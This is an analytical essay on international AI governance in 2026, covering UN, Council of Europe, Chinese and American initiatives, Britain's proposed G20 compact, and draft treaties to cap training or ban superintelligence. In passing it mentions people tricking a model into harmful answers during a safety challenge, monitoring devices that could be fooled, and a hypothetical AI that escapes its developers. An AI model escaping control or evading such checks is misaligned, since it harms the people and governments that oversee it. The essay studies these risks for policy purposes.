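The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, scientists and civil society. The scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a report there but made no policy recommendations, to keep its evidence out of politics. When the organisers asked participants before the meeting what mattered most, governments put building their own countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN majority for limits on frontier AI therefore looks unlikely even without American opposition. The General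 Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty in the table that sets rules for AI. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt national security. Each country also decides how to apply the principles to private companies, so the treaty would do little to slow a race even if both rivals joined.

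China's answer to these bodies is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues said it was more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought Chinese labs had helped poorer countries more by publishing models that anyone can use.

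### Joining one side

Many countries get their chips and their best models from the United States, so joining the American camp is an obvious choice. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led coalition to set AI rules. The existing American grouping, Pax Silica, mainly aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is nonbinding and had 24 signatories by the end of June.

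Such a coalition could make members' access to American technology depend on safety rules, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civilian nuclear power. But Pax Silica has no such bargain, and at its June summit the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement that favoured growth. Membership doesn't guarantee access either. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance after the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Some companies abroad are turning to Chinese models because American ones are expensive or hard to get.

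A country can join one side without refusing the other. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, and in September it signed a Norwegian and Finnish appeal for control of frontier AI. This is shrewd for a country with little AI of its own, since each step may bring access or goodwill and none seems to require much. If joining requires so little, a long list of members is poor evidence that an organisation matters.

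### Mediating

Both rivals have to find a mediator useful, but it doesn't have to be neutral. Finland hosted many of the SALT negotiations in Helsinki. In 1976 Sweden proposed the group of scientists that developed the monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban, and Swedes chaired the group for two decades.

Middle powers could do similar work on AI. Singapore or Switzerland might host the neutral data centre that some verification schemes need, or run competitions in which people try to fool the monitoring devices. The host would need enough expertise to notice if one side tampered with the equipment, and enough security to keep other countries' spies out.

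Hosting talks also gives a country some say over the agenda. Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has more influence than its technology would suggest, because it works with Washington on standards, with Beijing on its governance initiative and with Delhi on practical skills, without adopting anyone's programme. This approach works well when the guests want something from the host, but it gives ASEAN little power to make them discuss limits on their own best models.

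### Forming a bloc

On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland published the appeal that Kazakhstan joined. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission. It calls for:

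- mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents;
- UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

Four days later the number of countries had reached 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

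The signatories could turn the first request into law without anyone's permission. A developer might give up the Norwegian market to avoid a testing rule, but it would hesitate to leave Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and Singapore at once. But the appeal doesn't commit them to this, and each has a reason to let the others act first. If Canada makes data centres keep safety records and Norway doesn't, a company can build in Norway. If both do, the company has to look further, perhaps outside the bloc. The group also lacks most of the countries that control choke points in chipmaking. The Netherlands signed on the first day, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not.

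The treaty against landmines shows what a bloc can do without the great powers. Canada and Norway helped lead the effort that produced it in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, yet production and trade fell sharply, and the United States adopted parts of the ban as policy for a time. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided they needed mines again and left the treaty. States may keep a ban that a dangerous neighbour rejects for as long as they feel safe without the weapon. Similarly, a bloc could probably keep a rule on testing AI more easily than one that left its members without advanced AI.

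### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying something between mediation and a bloc. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the year to reach a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

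He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that nobody knows how far this will go (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

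The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea, so a deal there would cover nearly every country that matters for frontier AI. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can insist on weaker wording. Human control should be the easiest of the four topics to agree on, since Xi Jinping already calls for it and the phrase rules out very little. Disclosure would be more demanding, because governments would have to reveal failures they could otherwise hide.

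Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). At the UN in September, he called Britain America's closest ally and pointed to its ties with the EU, China, India and Brazil (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Burnham*). In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, even though Trump rejects the global rules Burnham is pushing for (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Beijing may reasonably doubt that Britain would be impartial. But Britain's closeness to Washington could also help, since the United States is currently harder than China to bring into any global agreement.

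The reaction has been cautious. Even before Burnham named the Compact, a White House official had said that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). A set of principles might avoid this objection, but the institution that Norway and Finland want would not. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico article, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

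Burnham also faces pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. He wants international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids a dispute with the United States over rules that would mainly affect American companies. But it leaves Britain asking the rest of the G20 for independent checks that its own law does not require. Its request would be more credible if it passed such a law first.

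### Does a binding agreement have to wait for a disaster?

Chatham House thinks that binding coordination on much of AI is nearly impossible for now. It argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies at home, and that China can't let outsiders inspect the weights of its models. Middle powers would rather have access to AI than restrict it. The UN can't enforce anything against the strongest states, and its texts tend to be weak because it seeks consensus. Chatham House therefore expects rapid progress only when the harm from doing nothing becomes too great, perhaps after AI failures freeze financial markets or show that people have less control over AI than they thought.

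Events in the autumn of 2026 support most of this. Chatham House had described AI as a peripheral concern for decision-makers, but by September leaders were talking about it constantly. Yet none of the new initiatives was binding, which suggests that conflicting interests were a bigger obstacle than lack of attention. The point about China is less certain, because inspectors may eventually be able to check a training run without seeing the weights.

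The contrary view is that governments can manage without one big agreement. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes and no one in charge. Climate policy works like this, with treaties, scientific panels, funds and clubs of cities. A patchwork lets willing countries start without waiting for the rest, and it can adapt as AI changes. Klein and Patrick accept that it can leave gaps and encourage forum shopping, in which a country that dislikes one body sets up or favours another. WAICO and Pax Silica already look a little like forum shopping.

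Turbov is more optimistic. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that they were converging on priorities such as accountability, data protection and security. The bodies still differ over methods, including how to provide transparency. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve AI-assisted decisions. Turbov thinks such rules can achieve the same purpose, so countries could recognise each other's rules without making them identical. He also expects this convergence to survive political quarrels because it comes from shared problems rather than negotiation.

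That is a good argument about hospitals, schools and government offices, but it applies much less to frontier AI, because documents that agree on accountability may still leave a lab free to build whatever it likes. Turbov's confidence in the G20, where he says each presidency has built on the last, also looks less justified now that the United States, which holds the 2026 presidency, has begun urging members not to create new oversight bodies.

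The two views are closer than they seem. Chatham House accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and it warns that a crisis produces good rules only if someone has prepared them in advance. Its example of Chernobyl illustrates this. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. Negotiators moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before.

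Something similar could happen with AI incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already has a system for classifying them, and the G7 has a framework for companies to report how they manage risks. American and Chinese officials have an incident channel but no agreed list of what to report. They could borrow from both, and may well do so in the weeks after the first serious accident if they haven't already.

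## How far could an agreement between rivals go?

The promises the United States and China have made so far don't restrict what AI either country can build. Several proposals would set limits, and the most ambitious is a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) that could last for decades.

### A ladder of proposals

The table lists six kinds of agreement, starting with those that would require states to give up least.

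| Agreement | What a state gives up | Main risk it reduces | Checking it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some secrets, and the chance to hide failures | War through miscalculation | Little, though neither side sees what the other leaves out |
| Shared testing standards | Time before release, some know-how about tests | Misuse and accidents | Outside evaluators with access to models |
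| Joint action against misuse by third parties | Freedom to publish dangerous models | Engineered pathogens and cybercrime | Mostly inspections by each government at home |
| Limits on military uses | Speed in battle, some options for attack | War through miscalculation | Very hard to check from outside |
| Caps on training | Faster progress, perhaps a lead | Loss of control | Chip register, meters, inspections at short notice |
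| Moratorium on ASI | The chance to get ASI first, many benefits of better AI | Loss of control and domination by a rival | The same, plus checks on research and on countries outside the agreement |

An agreement that requires states to give up more isn't always harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer chose a target or just approved the computer's choice. Neither the US nor China has explained how their Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A promise like this can hold without verification if neither side wants to break it.

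Scher and colleagues suggest a more demanding military promise, that neither country will be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Each side would give up an option it might badly want in a war over Taiwan, and violations could be hard to trace because cyberattackers can often hide who they are.

The United States and China both want to keep terrorists from making pathogens, but a rule against publishing dangerous models would affect them unequally. Several Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which wins them users abroad, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs secret. Beijing would probably be more willing to accept a rule covering only models that fail an agreed biology test than a general rule against open models.

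Small agreements might lead to larger ones. Scher and colleagues describe how the two governments could begin with joint declarations, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. Belfield is encouraged by the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But that agency took over a decade to reach its model agreement on inspections, and governments may not have that long with AI. A government may also be happy to stop after the easy steps.

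### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have also written a complete draft agreement, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025. Countries that joined would promise not to build ASI and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from building it. An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect data centres and decide which research to restrict.

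The rules for training a new model depend on how many operations it takes:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², which 16 H100 chips could reach in about a week, anyone may train without permission.

Many existing models are already above the limit. People could keep using them, but any further training could use at most 10²³ operations. Members would have 120 days to bring all larger groups of chips into monitored sites.

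Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. This is in its interest only if American leaders fear a catastrophe, or defeat by China, enough to give up the chance of winning. By their estimate, an American pause without China would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

China would gain more. It would get an equal say with the United States, and the draft approves chip sales between members by default, so most American limits on them would presumably end. Together these are a large inducement to join. The United States would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment, which would stop China from using the agreement to build up its factories and then leaving. More chips would still help China break out quickly, so the draft lets the council cap how many the world makes each year.

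Other countries would lose access to chips unless they joined. By joining, they would accept rules that Washington and Beijing could change without their agreement, since amendments need only the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger, and they leave room for more council members. They think a deal that bound only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the agreement needs to include other states.

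Taiwan, which China claims, is an especially awkward case. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories. But China would then have a say in how inspectors monitored Taiwan's most important industry, and Taiwan would have no vote.

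The draft is weakest where the two main members suspect each other. A member can request a surprise ("challenge") inspection, and the country concerned must give access within 24 hours. But the council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule would not work with only two members, but the draft could let each of them order a limited number of inspections alone. Even as the draft stands, the other side could at least take a veto as a sign that something might be wrong.

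If a state tries to build ASI, other members may respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its AI hardware. They must say publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop, and members promise not to retaliate. This might work against a small country, but a nuclear power under attack would be unlikely to keep that promise.

The agreement is also meant to be hard to leave. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither the United States nor China would plausibly do that while leaving. Each would stay mainly because it feared ASI and expected the other to resume racing if it left. If either reason no longer applied, the withdrawal clause would not keep it in the agreement.

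### Inspectors, chips and an allied project

Belfield describes three international institutions that could grow out of domestic regulation. His plans would let frontier AI development continue but change who may do it and under what conditions.

An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that members follow them and help members benefit from AI. It would start with the government institutes that already test models. Belfield expects it to begin without China because of the rivalry between the US and China, Chinese anger over export controls and fear of Chinese spying.

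The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to comply. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes nuclear exports depend on inspections. Belfield thinks exporters would support this because they would not want a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut their own rules.

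A country that buys all its chips abroad has good reason to stay in an agreement, because its chips go out of date and it would soon fall behind without new ones. But if it leaves, it keeps the chips it already has. The threat of losing future supplies should therefore work well against a government that slowly lets its standards slip, but badly against one that thinks it is six months from a decisive breakthrough.

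The offer is also less attractive to China than to, say, Saudi Arabia. In 2024, Belfield could present the agreement as a way for China to regain access to advanced chips. Washington has since offered China H200s without asking for safety standards in return, and Beijing has rationed them. The United States would have to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips.

Belfield's third institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies build frontier models together. He compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared costs while the United States led. He ranks it above private and purely national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. The United States would gain money, electricity, talent and more control over the chip supply chain, while allies would get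 access to the models and some influence, since they could withdraw their support.

The United States' partners in a joint AI project would want the terms in writing. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Belfield expects the United States to make the final decisions in the AI project too.

China would see a joint project as a stronger rival, but Belfield argues that it would have less to fear from one than from an American project, because a president could not easily persuade a dozen governments and several companies to join a surprise attack. The project could also share evidence about its training runs with Beijing, and the more its members invested in it, the less likely any of them would be to run an equally large project in secret. These are real advantages, but the arrangement would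 still keep China behind, and proposals that keep a rival behind have gone badly since the Baruch Plan.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently second. They conclude that Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual slowdown. Suppose Beijing values a mutual slowdown at 3 and carrying on as now at 4. It will refuse the slowdown unless Washington can credibly threaten to lower the value of carrying on to below 3, say to 2. But China can threaten American industry by withholding rare earths. Beijing must also believe that the pressure would end once it agreed, and Washington's frequent changes to its chip rules make that harder.

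### When would the limits end, and who decides?

A government is more likely to accept limits if it knows how it might get out of them. Finke looked at eight sets of past agreements, on subjects from warships to the ozone layer, and found that none named an achievement that would end the treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. For a cap on AI training, he rates several conditions that could allow governments to raise the limit.

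| Condition for relaxing the limit | Does it track the danger? | Is it clear when it is met? | Does it respect states' freedom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

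The "medium" rating for a lack of incidents seems too high. If only today's models are running, we would learn little from several years without incidents about how stronger models would behave, as Finke himself notes. Someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could also cause incidents on purpose.

Governments most want to know about progress on safety, but it is hard to test. Finke describes one attempt to measure whether people could trick a model into giving harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of trying, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Scher and colleagues would want years of success in safety research, agreement among safety researchers that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They accept that this could take decades.

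Few governments would let a panel of outside experts decide when they may compete again, and a government that worries most about unemployment may not trust a panel that worries most about extinction. Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. The governments would then have to accept those conditions, extend the limits by two years or end them.

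The two plans differ in what happens if governments disagree. Under Finke's, the limits would presumably lapse, so a government that wanted to race again would only have to wait and then refuse every proposal. The MIRI draft has no end date, and permanently loosening its limits requires both American and Chinese consent, so either country could keep them in place by refusing. Finke's version will appeal more to a state that joins reluctantly, and MIRI's to one that fears ASI. Finke acknowledges that a known end date also encourages companies to stockpile chips and plan their next training runs.

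The two plans also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would require only four months' notice, because a frontier data centre has been built in as little as that. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement might catch up before members could leave. If no such country existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. MIRI's plan would require 12 months' notice, which would give the remaining members longer to react.

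Rivals may not be able to keep a pause going for five years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower who both stop improving their AI while the world's computing power keeps growing. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because about 81% of its progress had come from the leader's work, and a leader that has stopped produces little new to learn from. After two years of pause, the follower has so much more computing power that it could catch up in 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring.

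In Gan's model, the pause can last if the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating.

| Assumption | How long both sides can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also commit to verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

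These figures come from an invented scenario, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. Gan also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which could make the pause shorter. But the direction of the effect is convincing. That effect is a problem for Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

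One remedy is to slow the growth of computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months even during the pause. The MIRI draft would let the council limit chip production and ban research into better AI chips. Those rules would give both sides longer to respond to cheating, though they look excessive if the aim is only to cap training runs. They would also make the agreement much more expensive for chipmakers, including those in Taiwan and South Korea.

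### Research, ratification and other obstacles

Stopping research is harder than counting chips, but a cap on training would soon lose its effect if research continued. Better methods have cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and be stationed inside some organisations, and whistleblowers could get asylum.

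They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and that AI will probably take over much of the work. Automated research leaves fewer people to interview but needs chips, which inspectors can monitor. These points fairly answer the worry about a large secret programme, but they don't help much against a few people working on an entirely different kind of AI with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues concede that such a project might escape notice.

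Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept the monitoring a moratorium would require. They suggest that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. But each side would then have to know what kind of AI the other was building, which is harder to check than how many chips it used.

An American president would also struggle to get the MIRI draft approved. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to agree to let Chinese inspectors refuse an American company permission to train a model. A ban on research would need new laws, which the courts might strike down. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech. Supporters can reply that voters may be more willing than politicians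 to accept such an agreement. Finke thinks public support is plausible in the United States and Britain, though there is little evidence from most other countries.

A long halt would also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Suppose AI would raise a country's growth from 2% to 4% a year. Its income would be about 18% lower after a ten-year halt than without one, and about 44% lower after thirty years. Many people would accept that loss to avoid a 10% chance of extinction, but few would accept it to avoid a one-in-a-million chance. Scher and colleagues' plan would reduce the loss by letting people use existing models and exempting things like medical AI and self-driving cars. Even so, someone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to reject the plan.

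The institutions meant to control AI could become too powerful. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block a medium-sized training run in any member country. China might, for example, block a hospital's model because the hospital's government had offended it over Taiwan. Governments could also use lists of restricted research to harass scientists they disliked. Belfield accepts a similar danger in his allied project, which might reduce the number of frontier developers from four or five to one.

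Scher and colleagues reply that an ASI built on the current path might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. If they are right about what ASI could do, control by two governments that can block each other is less frightening. Their comparison is weaker if several competing companies keep control of AI and none gains a decisive advantage from it. Belfield replies instead that rising costs are already pushing smaller developers out, so the choice may be between a few giant companies and a project that several democracies can question.

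### Should anyone plan for an agreement that is out of reach?

Scher and colleagues agree with their critics that governments are unwilling to sign such a treaty, but the two sides disagree about whether to work on one anyway.

The practical case against proposing a moratorium is that diplomats have limited time and goodwill. If American officials raise one while asking Beijing to report incidents, Beijing may suspect that the reports are the first step towards keeping China in second place. Senators may suspect that even a modest reporting channel will lead to Chinese inspectors in American laboratories. The Cold War gives some support to this worry, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline only after separating it from general disarmament.

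The case for planning is that opinion can change faster than officials can write a treaty. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* observed that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Even if the chance of an incident that makes leaders want real limits is only 5% a year, the chance of at least one within five years is about 23%. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on early warnings within months because they already had guidelines to work from.

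Governments may also become willing to restrain AI only when it is too late. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for preserving their ability to stop further development if they come to see it as an unacceptable risk. They could lose that ability if chips spread to places nobody monitors, or if developers train models that are dangerous merely to run. Inspectors would then have to watch how people used AI as well as how they trained it, and check even small groups of chips. The MIRI draft assumed in 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. By late 2026, companies were using AI to help build its successors, so the draft may already need stricter rules.

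Both arguments have merit, and governments can address much of each by preparing for a moratorium separately from current negotiations. The United States and China can each track chips, test monitoring devices and plan for emergencies without mentioning a moratorium to the other. Scher and colleagues recommend steps like these, along with avoiding secret data centres. Most of these steps would also help enforce export controls or investigate an accident, so a hawk could support them.

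Planners should also prepare for a scare that makes rivals less willing to cooperate. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, shocked Washington, and Truman responded a few months later by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. An American AI that escaped its developers and damaged both the United States and China might make a cap on training possible. A sudden Chinese breakthrough would frighten American leaders just as much, but they would probably want to spend more on catching up.
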